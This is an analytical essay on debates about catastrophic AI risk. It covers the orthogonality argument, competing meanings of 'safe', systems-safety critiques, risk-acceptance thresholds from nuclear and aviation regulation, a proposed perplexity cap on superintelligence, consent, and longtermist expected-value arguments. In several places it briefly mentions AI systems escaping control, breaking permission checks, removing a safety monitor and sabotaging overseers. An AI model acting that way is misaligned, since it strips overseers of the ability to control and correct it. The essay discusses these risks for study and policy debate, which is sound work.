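Defenders of the standard argument can reply by consistently using "intelligence" to mean skill at achieving goals across many fields, including science, hacking and persuasion. A system with enough of this skill could escape human control, and the definition leaves its goals open. The system could also reflect on its goals, in the sense of understanding every argument against them, without changing them. For example, a system whose goal is to make paperclips could work out that giving up this goal would lead to fewer paperclips.

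Müller and Cannon might answer that a truly general intelligence would do more than calculate in this way. The disagreement is then about whether understanding what is good tends to make an agent want it. Philosophers have disputed this for centuries, and nobody should stake human survival on the answer being yes. Yudkowsky and Soares also don't need to assume that any goal is possible, only that training doesn't reliably produce the goals we want. The objection does challenge the claim that skill at finding means to a goal would be enough to overpower humanity. Defenders of that claim have to support it with evidence about machines instead of a definition of intelligence.

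### Safe for whom?

"Safety" can be ambiguous too. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2020) illustrates this with a dispute over Rekognition, Amazon's face-recognition service. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used the software to compare members of Congress with public arrest photos. The software wrongly matched some members, 40% of whom were people of colour. The ACLU concluded that the system was unsafe for uses such as policing. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set a lower confidence threshold than the company recommended for such a sensitive task.

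Better measurements wouldn't have ended the dispute, because Amazon was thinking of customers who use the product as it recommends, while the ACLU was thinking of anyone the police might wrongly identify. If nobody raises the question, the designers' meaning tends to prevail because they have already built it into the product. Dobbe and colleagues want developers to give the people affected ways to object during design, training and deployment. They add that numerical thresholds alone can't settle hard choices between values.

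An engineer who works on catastrophic risk can accept this and still say that vagueness matters mostly in borderline cases. A system that kills everyone is unsafe by both Amazon's standard and the ACLU's. The engineer can add that people who win an argument about how a system should behave still need someone who can change its behaviour. This reply works less well for slow catastrophes, such as the gradual decay of institutions that Kasirzadeh describes, because people may disagree at every step about whether anything has gone wrong.

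Some social theorists think the alignment problem, as researchers usually state it, leaves out politics. They criticise the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which asked AI companies for a six-month pause and warned of a race to build digital minds that even their creators couldn't control. These theorists, some of whom draw on Marx, think this way of describing AI treats machines as if they were alive, as Victorian writers did with factories. In their view, identifiable companies and governments control AI and steer it for their own ends. Better algorithms or better moral philosophy won't change whose ends AI serves, they argue, so they want citizens to take part in the decisions.

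The engineering view is right that people decide what to build, and the treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares want depends on that. But the owner of a steam engine may choose whether to light the fire and still be unable to stop the boiler from bursting. Engineers can recognize this risk without believing that machines have a will. A chess program has no feelings about winning, yet it finds moves that its programmers didn't foresee.

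The engineers' most important reply is that social analysis doesn't show how to make a system controllable. It can identify who profits from an unsafe agent and who could stop its release. But a company that listened to the public and changed its aims would still need to know how to keep its agent from removing the safety monitor.

### When every part works

Researchers who study industrial accidents criticise AI safety on grounds more familiar to engineers. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that safety is a property of the whole system, including its managers, incentives and working habits. (AUC, or "area under the curve", is a common measure of a model's performance.) Accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification, so good results on alignment benchmarks, though necessary, don't establish that a system is safe.

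Boeing's 737 MAX shows how an argument much like a safety case can go wrong. Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem was safe because it had performed well in a military tanker, but the version in the passenger jet differed in important ways, and nobody told the pilots. Fatal accidents followed, and the whole fleet was grounded for well over a year. Kroll and colleagues blame business pressure for suppressing safety work that might have exposed the problem.

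They also distrust calculations that multiply small chances of failure. This distrust is reasonable, because one rushed organisation could neglect every safeguard at once. Kroll and colleagues recommend senior roles for safety staff and incentives for "curmudgeons", people who habitually look for faults.

Engineers have good reason to accept these lessons, and a safety case can cover staffing and incentives as well as test scores. But Kroll and colleagues draw mainly on disasters, such as the loss of *Challenger*, in which somebody knew about the hazard and the organisation failed to act. Perhaps nobody would know about the hazards of a system far more capable than its makers.

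Sometimes even experts don't know enough to predict a danger. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, gives the example of Castle Bravo, an American thermonuclear bomb test in 1954. The bomb's designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15, because they wrongly believed that one of the two forms of lithium in it would stay inert. A more cautious organisation might have cleared a larger area, but it would have needed better physics to predict the blast.

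Kroll and colleagues reject questions about the risk from hypothetical future AI, especially when these distract from systems already in use. This is hard to reconcile with safety engineering, which tries to remove hazards at the design stage.

### Safer matches

Michael Nielsen, a scientist who took part in OpenAI's founding meeting in 2015 and then declined further involvement, worries about what happens if alignment research succeeds, and thinks much of it may increase the danger. A deep understanding of nature can do harm as well as good. Knowing how a virus evades the immune system can help biologists design better gene therapies, but it could also help someone design a pandemic. An AI that speeds up science will therefore speed up the discovery of weapons, including some nobody has yet imagined.

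Safeguards inside the AI are easy to remove. The makers of Evo 2, a model trained on the genomes of many organisms, left out viruses that infect humans and other complex life, but Nielsen thinks others could almost certainly undo this with further training on those viruses. Researchers spent only a few hundred dollars making an open language model far more helpful to someone seeking pandemic agents. Nielsen also describes "market-supplied safety", in which techniques such as RLHF make AI more pleasant and predictable, so companies can sell more of it and build the next system sooner.

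He compares aligning an AI to making matches safe. Societies protect themselves from fire mostly by changing the world around the match, through building materials, inspections and fire codes. These measures cost the United States more than $300 billion a year. He calls this kind of protection "external alignment". It is slow and expensive, and companies have little incentive to pay for it.

Readers of an earlier essay by Nielsen defended alignment research. One noted that rogue systems might not need any new weapon, since they could run ordinary robots and infrastructure until they were able to cut off what people need to live. The same reader suggested that an AI might learn to follow a principle such as not developing technologies that human institutions can't keep up with. Nielsen would answer that one well-behaved system doesn't stop somebody else from building a different one. Another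 reader argued that external defences are only temporary and that an aligned superintelligence could offer lasting protection. This might overcome Nielsen's objection, but only by giving one system, or whoever directs it, enormous power over everyone else.

Whether alignment research helps overall depends on the size of two effects that nobody has measured. Suppose it cuts the chance that a rogue system destroys humanity from 10% to 4%, but also speeds up progress, which raises the chance that people destroy humanity with some new technology from 5% to 9%. The total risk falls from 15% to 13%, so the research is worth doing. If the risk from people rises to 12% instead, the total is 16% and the research has made things worse. The kind of research also matters. Making a chatbot agreeable clearly helps to sell it, but it is less obvious that testing whether a model would sabotage its overseers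 has commercial value. Nielsen believes that nearly all of the work at the leading companies serves their business goals, but his argument is more convincing for the chatbot work than for the sabotage tests.

Nielsen doesn't want engineers to abandon control. In his version of the alignment problem, a civilisation must keep supplying enough safety to flourish while preserving humane values, and keeping AI from going rogue is one part of that. Another part is surveillance, which has helped to reduce the dangers of fire, aviation and nuclear materials but gives the watchers power over the people they watch. Nielsen hopes that cryptography can limit this power, for example by allowing a laboratory's DNA order to be screened while encrypted. Engineers would have to make such a system work, and somebody would have to tell them which sequences to look for.

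## How much risk is acceptable, and who decides?

No screening system for DNA orders catches every dangerous one, so the people who run these systems have to decide how many misses to tolerate. Airlines, nuclear plants and chemical plants have faced similar decisions for decades, and their regulators have written rules for how much risk is acceptable. AI companies and governments are now borrowing from those rules.

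### Rules for dangerous industries

One common rule limits the chance that an activity kills any particular person in a year. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), British nuclear regulators call the risk of death to a member of the public "unacceptable" above one in 10,000 for each year a plant runs, and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. The rule reflects a moral choice to put fairness to individuals ahead of the total benefit, so an operator can't justify a greater danger to a few neighbours by pointing to cheap electricity for millions.

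A limit on each person's risk of death doesn't distinguish between people dying separately and everyone dying at once. Suppose AI exposed everyone on Earth to a one in 10,000 chance of death each year. This could mean about 800,000 separate deaths a year, or a one in 10,000 annual chance that everyone dies at once. Each person's risk is the same in both cases, so the limit would permit both or neither, even though the second adds up to about a 1% chance of extinction per century.

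Some regulators therefore set stricter limits for accidents with many deaths. Under a Dutch guideline, an accident that kills ten or more people at a hazardous site, such as a chemical plant, should happen no more than once in 100,000 years. The limit is once in 10 million years for 100 deaths and once in a billion years for 1,000. Each tenfold rise in deaths requires the accident to be a hundred times rarer, so a death in a large accident counts for more than a death in a small one. Defenders can argue that a large accident destroys a whole community as well as the people in it. Critics can reply that every victim loses the same thing, and that the money spent on meeting the stricter limits might have saved more lives on the roads.

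Extending the Dutch formula to eight billion deaths would set the limit at about one in 60 billion trillion per year. No test could show that an AI system met it. The formula was meant for chemical plants, and whether losing everyone is that much worse than the sum of the individual deaths is a moral question.

British law also requires operators to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). An operator may refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes, so someone has to decide how much an operator should spend to save a life. The British government values preventing a road death at roughly £2 million, so a £1 million measure that would save one life is clearly reasonable, and a £100 million one probably isn't.

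ALARP can be very demanding when applied to AI. A delay that cost £4 billion and cut the chance of extinction by one in 100,000 would save 80,000 lives in expectation, at £50,000 each. That is very cheap by the standards of road safety, if the estimate is right and the delay itself causes no deaths.

Koessler and colleagues point out that people who choose a rule of this kind rarely state the ethical view behind it. That view is easier to see in some rules, such as the stricter limits that American oil and gas facilities must observe near schools, hospitals and prisons, where people are less able to protect themselves.

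### One accident in ten million flights

Price, who argued that graver dangers deserve attention even when they are less likely, suggests commercial aviation as a safety standard for AI. He assumes about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, which is roughly one accident in 10 million flights. He offers this rate as "a very crude upper bound" on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the human species.

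A one-in-10-million chance of killing all eight billion people means 800 expected deaths each time someone runs the risk, more than the 583 killed in the worst crash in aviation history. Airlines risk a crash 36.5 million times a year, and the public tolerates this partly because other flights continue after a crash. If each flight had a one-in-10-million chance of ending humanity, we would probably be extinct within a year.

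Price doesn't say what should count as a "flight" for AI. The table applies his limit to three possible units, using an invented example in which 20 developers each release ten major models a year.

| The limit applies to | Chance of extinction per year | Chance per century | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI in the world, each year | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 800 |
| Each developer, each year | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 16,000 |
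| Each model | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500 | 160,000 |

The same limit allows 200 times as much risk in the bottom row as in the top one, and no measurement can determine which row is right. If the limit applies to each model, the total risk can grow with every release. If it applies to each developer, the total can grow whenever a new company enters the industry. A worldwide limit stops that growth, but somebody then has to divide the permitted risk among rivals. If the first few companies used all of it, latecomers would complain, much as poorer countries do about carbon emissions.

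Aviation also uses more than one unit of risk. American regulators say that failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. This limit isn't comparable with Price's figure, which is a hundred times higher but is per flight and includes accidents from any cause, such as pilot error.

A strict limit also gives little protection if the estimates are wrong. After the *Challenger* disaster, NASA's managers told investigators that they aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure per launch. NASA's engineers told the physicist Richard Feynman that the risk was about one in 100. At the risk the managers aimed for, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for more than 270 years before expecting to lose one. Over the whole programme, it flew 135 missions and lost two shuttles.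 The managers could have met their target only by fixing the faults that their engineers were describing.

### Limits on risk and limits on ability

A *risk threshold* for AI is a stated level of risk, or a measurable stand-in for it, beyond which a developer must stop or add safeguards. Koessler and colleagues reserve the term for limits on the likelihood and severity of harm, which they compare with two stand-ins. The first, a compute threshold, is a limit on how much calculation is used in training. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Compute is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only to select models for closer inspection. The second, a capability threshold, depends on what the model can do. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*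 (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have safety frameworks of this type.

In principle, Koessler and colleagues prefer to limit risk directly, but they think estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to base release decisions on. They recommend that companies first choose an acceptable level of risk, then use it to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds.

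Suppose a regulator decides that AI may add at most a one in 10,000 chance per year of a biological attack that kills a million people. Suppose also that analysts expect ten groups a year to attempt one, and estimate that a model able to guide a novice through every step would give each group a one in 1,000 chance of success. Without safeguards, the added risk is 10 × 0.001, or 1% a year. To meet the limit, safeguards have to stop 99% of the groups, and the regulator can make that a rule for any model with this ability. If the regulator had accepted a one in 1,000 chance, stopping 90% would have been enough.

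A company could follow the finished rule without seeing the figure of one in 10,000 on which it depends. A company that picks a capability threshold without first choosing a level of risk still accepts some risk, and may not know how much. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable", and the agreement let them define those thresholds by capability alone.

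Koessler and colleagues argue that a company that has committed to a numerical risk limit will find it harder to convince itself, once a model is finished, that slightly more danger is acceptable. A common limit would also help the company spend its safety budget consistently across different threats. But a fixed limit gives the company a reason to produce low risk estimates, and NASA's history suggests this is a serious worry. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions without dictating them.

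Whoever sets the acceptable level of risk has to decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should matter, and what to do when all of these are uncertain. Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators are the most legitimate people to make these decisions. Their reason must be that regulators answer to the public, since the companies usually know more about AI than regulators do.

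### Europe leaves the criteria to the companies

The European Union has taken a middle course. Companies that sign its 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must state in advance how they will judge whether each systemic risk, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control, is acceptable. Their criteria must include measurable tiers based on what a model can do, with at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. They must justify the criteria, leave a safety margin, and hold a model back or add safeguards if the risk is unacceptable.

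Independent experts drafted the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI after consulting companies, academics and campaigners, but they left each company to write its own criteria for acceptable risk. The European Commission's AI Office can question those criteria, but the Code sets no maximum probability of disaster for it to enforce. Two companies could therefore tolerate very different risks and both follow the Code.

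This arrangement has practical advantages, since the companies know their models best and a number fixed in 2025 might have become outdated. But it also lets private companies make a public choice. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (Orwat, Bareis and colleagues, 2022) criticised the AI Act on similar grounds when it was still a proposal. It pointed out that most providers of "high-risk" systems would assess their own compliance, and would therefore have to decide what the rights in question mean, how to measure damage to them, and how much damage to accept.

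Fairness is one example. Suppose that 80 of 100 loan applicants in one group would repay, and 40 of 100 in another. A bank whose software predicted repayment perfectly would approve 80 people from the first group and 40 from the second. The software would be perfectly fair by measures that compare error rates, because it makes no errors, but very unfair by demographic parity, which compares approval rates. An official who asks the bank for its "risk of discrimination" will get a number that depends on which measure the bank chose.

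Anyone who uses either measure also assumes that software should be judging the applicants at all. Orwat and colleagues cite a Finnish tribunal that objected to assessing a person's creditworthiness from statistics about other people. If people have a right not to be judged this way, a lower error rate doesn't make it acceptable. Under European law, human dignity is inviolable, and it is hard to say what probability of violating it would be acceptable.

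Orwat and colleagues are concerned with fundamental rights, but their argument also matters for catastrophes. Everyone agrees that mass death is bad, but a company that writes its own criteria under the Code still chooses what probability of it to accept. Engineers may not notice that they are making this choice, because standard practice treats it as part of the technical work. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, explain that international standards include "risk evaluation", the step that determines whether a risk is acceptable, within risk assessment. A common tool for this step is a grid of likelihood against severity, and somebody has to decide which squares count as unacceptable.

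### A limit on intelligence

In late 2026 the leading companies began to argue openly about where to stop. On November 30, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

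For a yardstick, they suggested *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. Their colleague Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had argued for it a week earlier. A language model reads some text and gives a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. If it gave probability *p* to the one that actually came, its loss on that word is −ln *p*. A model that gave the right word a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69, and one that gave it 5% has a loss of 3.0. Testers average this over a large amount of text the model hasn't seen, and then

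perplexity = e^(average loss)

A model that always gave the right word a one in four chance would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words. Lower is better. OpenAI has published scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and less than 0.8 for its latest models, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity can't be lower than 1, but these scores can because they are its logarithm, which is the average loss, as Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

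Predicting text can serve as a test of intelligence because it rewards many kinds of knowledge. Understanding a proof, for example, helps in predicting its last line. Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss, a model's error in predicting text, has remained a good measure of progress while many other tests have become obsolete.

Its main weakness is that it measures only pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, and not the reinforcement learning that companies then use to teach the model to solve problems and carry out tasks. Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of Anthropic, replied to OpenAI for his company on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures Kaplan used for four OpenAI models, with ability scored on Anthropic's version of a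 broad index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |

A rule against any loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was much more capable. Kaplan also warned that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much progress such a limit would miss. Among models that anyone can download, ability at a given perplexity rose about half as fast as at the frontier. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

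Companies could also cheat on a perplexity limit. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Since it gives zero probability to any text with a Z, its perplexity is infinite, and it would comply with any limit. An auditor would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one. A company could instead obey the limit, keep discovering better training methods, and jump ahead when the limit loosened. Larsen and colleagues still support a perplexity limit, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance, because it would gain some time and others could improve the standard later.

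Kaplan would replace the single limit with several measures. One would score ability after all training is complete, another would test whether models can evade monitors, and a third would track how much AI speeds up AI research. These would capture much of what perplexity misses. They also fit Kaplan's aim of preventing AI from improving itself without human oversight. Someone more worried about bioterrorism would want different tests, so even the choice of measures depends on which harms people most want to avoid.

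Even if everyone agreed on a perfect measure of AI ability, people would still have to decide how much danger to accept for the sake of new medicines or of staying ahead of a rival. Similarly, a town where every car had a perfect speedometer would still have to weigh drivers' time against children's lives when choosing between a speed limit of 20 and 30 miles an hour. Pachocki would tie the limits on AI to how well developers can understand and monitor their models, which is sensible, but somebody must still decide how often a monitor may fail.

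OpenAI's reason for a limit depends on another value, that humans should direct their own future. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Altman and Brockman's view that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. Someone who cared only about health and happiness might be glad to hand over control to such a system, but Altman and Brockman would rather never build it. Many people will agree with them, though testing the system could not show that they are right.

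In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary on their post, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is fair if the companies decide for themselves when to loosen a limit, but too harsh if an independent body decides, since towns also raise speed limits when they improve a road. OpenAI says that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence.

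### Must people agree to the risk?

A surgeon needs a patient's consent before performing a dangerous operation. On one view, a company that builds an AI system with some chance of killing everyone likewise needs permission from the people whose lives it is risking. Users who accept a chatbot's terms can consent only to risks to themselves.

If everyone had to agree, however, one refusal among eight billion people would stop any project. Nobody could drive a car either, because every journey slightly endangers pedestrians who never agreed to it. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has proposed a weaker condition, that a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed. Pedestrians, for example, benefit from ambulances and deliveries. AI might meet this condition for someone who receives the medicines it makes possible, but the condition would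 be harder to meet for a farmer in a poor country who faced the same risk of extinction and got almost nothing in return.

A stronger argument against halting AI is that a halt also harms people who never agreed to it. Suppose a year's delay would cut the chance of extinction by one in 10,000, saving 800,000 lives in expectation, but would also postpone treatments that could have saved a million people. Those people didn't choose the delay, and in this example it would lead to more deaths than it prevents, at least if we count only people alive today.

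Supporters of a halt can answer that causing a danger is different from withholding a benefit. A patient who needs a kidney may not take one from an unwilling stranger, even to save his own life. A developer who releases a risky system creates a new danger, while a government that delays it leaves people with the illnesses they already had. But the government also forcibly stops a willing developer from helping a willing patient, which needs a justification. Protecting others can justify such force. The police may stop a man from driving his injured friend to hospital through a crowd. If the road is nearly empty, whether they should stop him depends on how likely he is to hit someone. The case for a halt likewise depends on the size of the risk.

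Supporters of a ban can also argue that it can be reversed, unlike extinction. This is a good reason to prefer delay when the odds are unclear, though some patients may die waiting for treatments that AI could have helped develop.

Society can't require everyone's consent, because some people would refuse the risk and others would refuse a halt to AI development. People exposed to a risk can still demand a fair procedure, in which they know about the risk and have some say over it. The astronauts on *Challenger* had volunteered for a dangerous job, but nobody told them that engineers had spent the previous evening arguing against the launch. The public also lacks information about the risks of AI. Anthropic's published risk report left out examples that lowered METR's reviewers' opinion of the company's monitoring.

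A company that sets its own limit fails this test even if the limit is strict. An elected legislature does better because voters can remove its members. Regulators can also consult the public before they set a limit, as American nuclear regulators did in the 1980s. But an AI catastrophe wouldn't be confined to one country. If Congress accepted a one in 10 million risk of extinction on behalf of about 340 million Americans, it would also be accepting that risk for more than seven billion people who can't vote in American elections.

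## Does the ethical case depend on contested moral theories?

People who haven't been born can't vote, and they never would be born if AI wiped out humanity. On the ethical framing, AI risk matters because of what a catastrophe would destroy, so the first task is to work out how much would be lost.

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with a war that kills everyone. At today's population, the second war would kill about 80 million more people, adding only 1% to the death toll. Parfit thought it would be many times worse, because it would also end human history, which might otherwise continue for billions of years.

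Much of the research on existential risk agrees with Parfit. Critics say it does so by relying on moral theories few people hold. If they are right, someone who rejects those theories may have no reason to share the alarm.

### Bostrom's sum

In his 2013 paper, Bostrom estimated the stakes from assumptions he considered conservative. Humanity never leaves Earth, its population stays at one billion, and it survives for another billion years. If each person lives for 100 years, there will be 10¹⁶ future lives, or ten million billion. Now suppose that someone can cut the chance of an existential catastrophe by one-millionth of one percentage point, which is 10⁻⁸. The expected gain is

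10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸

or 100 million lives. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, compares such claims with malaria nets, which can save a life for about $5,000. Saving 100 million lives at that price would cost $500 billion, so by Bostrom's sum a donor should pay nearly that much for a reduction in risk too small for anyone to detect. The numbers grow much larger if our descendants settle other galaxies and run conscious minds on computers. Bostrom has suggested that there could then be 10⁵⁸ lives.

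Anyone who accepts the expected-value calculation relies on forecasts of how long humanity would survive and how many people there would be. They also accept three moral claims: that a life in the distant future counts as much as one today, that bringing a happy person into existence is as good as saving one, and that we should maximise expected value even when the probabilities are minute.

### How long would the future be?

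Thorstad, a philosopher, accepts these moral claims for the sake of argument and disputes the forecasts. Bostrom's calculation assumes that humanity will be safe for a billion years after it escapes a given catastrophe. But many people who worry about existential risk, including Ord, think the danger this century is high. If a similar danger returns every century, humanity would probably survive one disaster only to succumb to a later one, so preventing the first would save far fewer future lives than Bostrom calculates.

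Thorstad works with a risk of 20% per century. Humanity then has an 80% chance of reaching the end of this century, a 64% chance of reaching the end of the next, and so on. The expected number of centuries that humanity completes is

0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 0.8/0.2 = 4

With a billion lives in each century, the expected future contains 4 billion lives instead of 10¹⁶. If humanity survives this century, it gains this century plus an expected four more, or 5 billion lives. Bostrom's 10⁻⁸ reduction in this century's risk is therefore worth 50 lives.

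The table repeats the calculation for other levels of risk. The last column shows the expected number of lives saved by cutting this century's risk by one-millionth of a percentage point.

| Risk of extinction per century | Expected future lives | Lives saved by the cut |
|---|---|---|
| None after this century | 10 million billion | 100 million |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 billion | 10,000 |
| 1% | about 100 billion | 1,000 |
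| 20% | 4 billion | 50 |

Bostrom could reply that he meant an extra 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving the whole billion years. Thorstad answers that this would be an enormous achievement. To have even that small a chance, humanity would need to bring the risk in each century below about one in 540,000, which is more than 100,000 times lower than 20%. People alive today may be able to make this century safer, but they have little control over the risk a million years from now.

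Thorstad's other objection is about population. Birth rates have fallen below replacement level in most rich countries and are falling elsewhere. The economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculate that if the world settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even without a catastrophe. This projection spans many centuries, so it is speculative too. It leaves out digital minds, and a modest rise in family size would overturn it. But assuming a constant population of one billion for a billion years is no longer obviously cautious.

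In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad uses a simple model to argue that reducing risk by a given proportion is worth no more when the risk is high. In the model, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century of human life, whether the risk is 20% or 2%. At 20%, the cut removes two percentage points of risk but protects a future expected to last only five centuries. At 2%, it removes only 0.2 points but protects a future expected to last fifty centuries.

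The best reply is that we live in a "time of perils", when risk is high because we have acquired dangerous technologies before learning to manage them, but will soon fall to a very low level if we survive. Suppose the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% thereafter. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 16 centuries of human life. If the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, the same cut is worth only 2.8, because humanity will probably die out before reaching safety. Thorstad draws an analogy with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend, they should do a great deal to survive until Monday, but if it lasts a year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do and might as well enjoy the time they have.

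Ord hopes the risk will fall this far because humanity will grow wiser, and the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies will spend more on safety. Thorstad thinks the appeal to wisdom lacks detail. He responds to Aschenbrenner that new safety technology can itself be dangerous, since a machine that deflects asteroids away from Earth could also deflect them towards it. He leaves aside the suggestion that AI could end the dangerous period, perhaps by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage every risk. That suggestion matters most for AI, because anyone who expects an aligned superintelligence to protect humanity also has a reason to expect a long future.

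Doubting the time of perils isn't enough to defeat Bostrom's calculation either. If there is a 1% chance that humanity will be safe for a billion years after this century, his tiny reduction in risk is still worth a million lives. The result stays large under almost any doubt, as long as a small chance of a vast future remains. Some people see this as a reason to act on the calculation, while others see the same weakness as in Pascal's mugging, where a big enough number outweighs any improbability.

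### The techno-utopian approach

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp worked at two of the field's leading centres, in Oxford and Cambridge, when they released *Democratising Risk* in 2021, and they revised it as a book chapter in 2024. They think the most influential work on existential risk is based on three main ideas.

The first is transhumanism, the view that it would be good to explore ways of living beyond the human, such as much longer lives, greater intelligence and minds that run on computers. The second is total utilitarianism, which values trillions of such beings far more highly than the few billion people alive now. The third is strong longtermism, which goes beyond the longtermist view that our effects on the far future matter greatly and holds that they matter most.

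Transhumanism describes a future of enormous value, total utilitarianism makes losing that value the worst thing that could happen, and strong longtermism makes preventing the loss our overriding duty. Cremer and Kemp call this combination the "techno-utopian approach". They use it as an ideal type, a simplified model like "capitalism", so a writer can fit the description without holding every part of it. To show its influence, they counted 1,046 citations of Bostrom's 2002 and 2013 papers by May 2021. A 2018 paper that offered a different way of classifying the risks had 24 citations, though it had been out for much less time.

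Cremer and Kemp argue that hardly anyone shares this outlook. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories to which total utilitarianism belongs. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of the 760 members who replied were men. Cremer and Kemp accept that an unpopular view may be true, but they worry that nobody knows which moral theory is right, so it is dangerous to let one small group's theory guide decisions that affect everyone.

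They also call the field elitist, in two senses. Its researchers influence policy but aren't representative of the world's population. The researchers also cluster in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and much of their money comes from billionaires and millionaires. By 2021 their ideas had reached the British prime minister and a report by the UN Secretary-General.

Some researchers reply that a specialised field needn't mirror public opinion. Ornithologists care more about birds than most people do, and few people would object to that. Likewise, people who care most about the far future will naturally study threats to it, while people with other values run hospitals, charities and trade unions. Everyone may do better, by their own standards, if each group works on what it cares about most.

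Freedom to specialise is a good defence of research but a weaker defence of policy. If ornithologists proposed closing half a country's farms to protect nesting birds, farmers and shoppers would expect a say. Someone who proposes worldwide surveillance to prevent extinction is also asking for more than the freedom to specialise. A defender can answer that parliaments, courts and rival lobbies will still have a say. How reassuring this is depends on how much influence the field has gained, and over whom.

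Another reply to the charge of elitism is that democracies represent people who are alive, so a field that represents future generations may correct an imbalance. But future people haven't appointed anyone to represent them. A longtermist who wants to fill the galaxy with digital minds and a conservationist who wants to leave a clean, quiet planet both claim to act in future people's interests.

Many researchers also reject the label. Some deny that any such approach dominates the field, and others object that "utopian" mocks people who study how civilisation might end. Treating the approach as an ideal type makes the criticism hard to answer, because someone who rejects one pillar can still be grouped with those who hold all three. An engineer can try to stop a model from disabling its monitor without having a view about humanity's future in the galaxy.

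### Hazards and the people in their way

Cremer and Kemp's second criticism is about method, and it would hold even if everyone were a total utilitarian. They say that existential risk researchers list hazards, such as engineered pandemics, AI and asteroids, and ask whether each could kill everyone. Experts on natural disasters and climate change also consider *exposure* (how many people are in harm's way), *vulnerability* (how easily the hazard hurts them) and *response* (the harm people do in reacting to it).

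Suppose an AI system helps criminals attack a country's power grid. The attack is the hazard. Exposure is greater if every hospital draws on the same grid, and vulnerability is greater if the hospitals have no generators. If the government panics and shuts down the telephone network, its response adds to the deaths. A researcher who studied only the attacking system would miss several ways to save lives, some of them cheap. Ord, for instance, considers supervolcanoes as a possible existential catastrophe, but Cremer and Kemp point out that a smaller eruption could be catastrophic if it struck critical infrastructure and the failures spread.

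Cremer and Kemp think that looking for a single hazard that could kill everyone also favours speculation. Climate scientists have a lot of data, which limits the stories they can tell, but nobody had data on superintelligence, so a complete story about extinction was easier to invent. They warn that a field run this way "will end up writing science fiction".

That charge is now somewhat weaker, because companies have since documented models that break permission checks and, in one case, remove a safety monitor. Researchers can therefore study some of the relevant behaviour directly. A hazard that can think also deserves special attention. Unlike a flood, a hostile system much cleverer than its makers might search for whichever vulnerability they had failed to fix. Generators would still help against weaker systems and human attackers, which are likely to come first.

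### Is the technology coming anyway?

Cremer and Kemp cite a best guess of at most a 0.05% chance per century of human extinction from natural causes, compared with Ord's estimate of one in six for all existential risks. Nearly all the danger comes from things that people build, so Cremer and Kemp ask why the field has so rarely proposed not building them.

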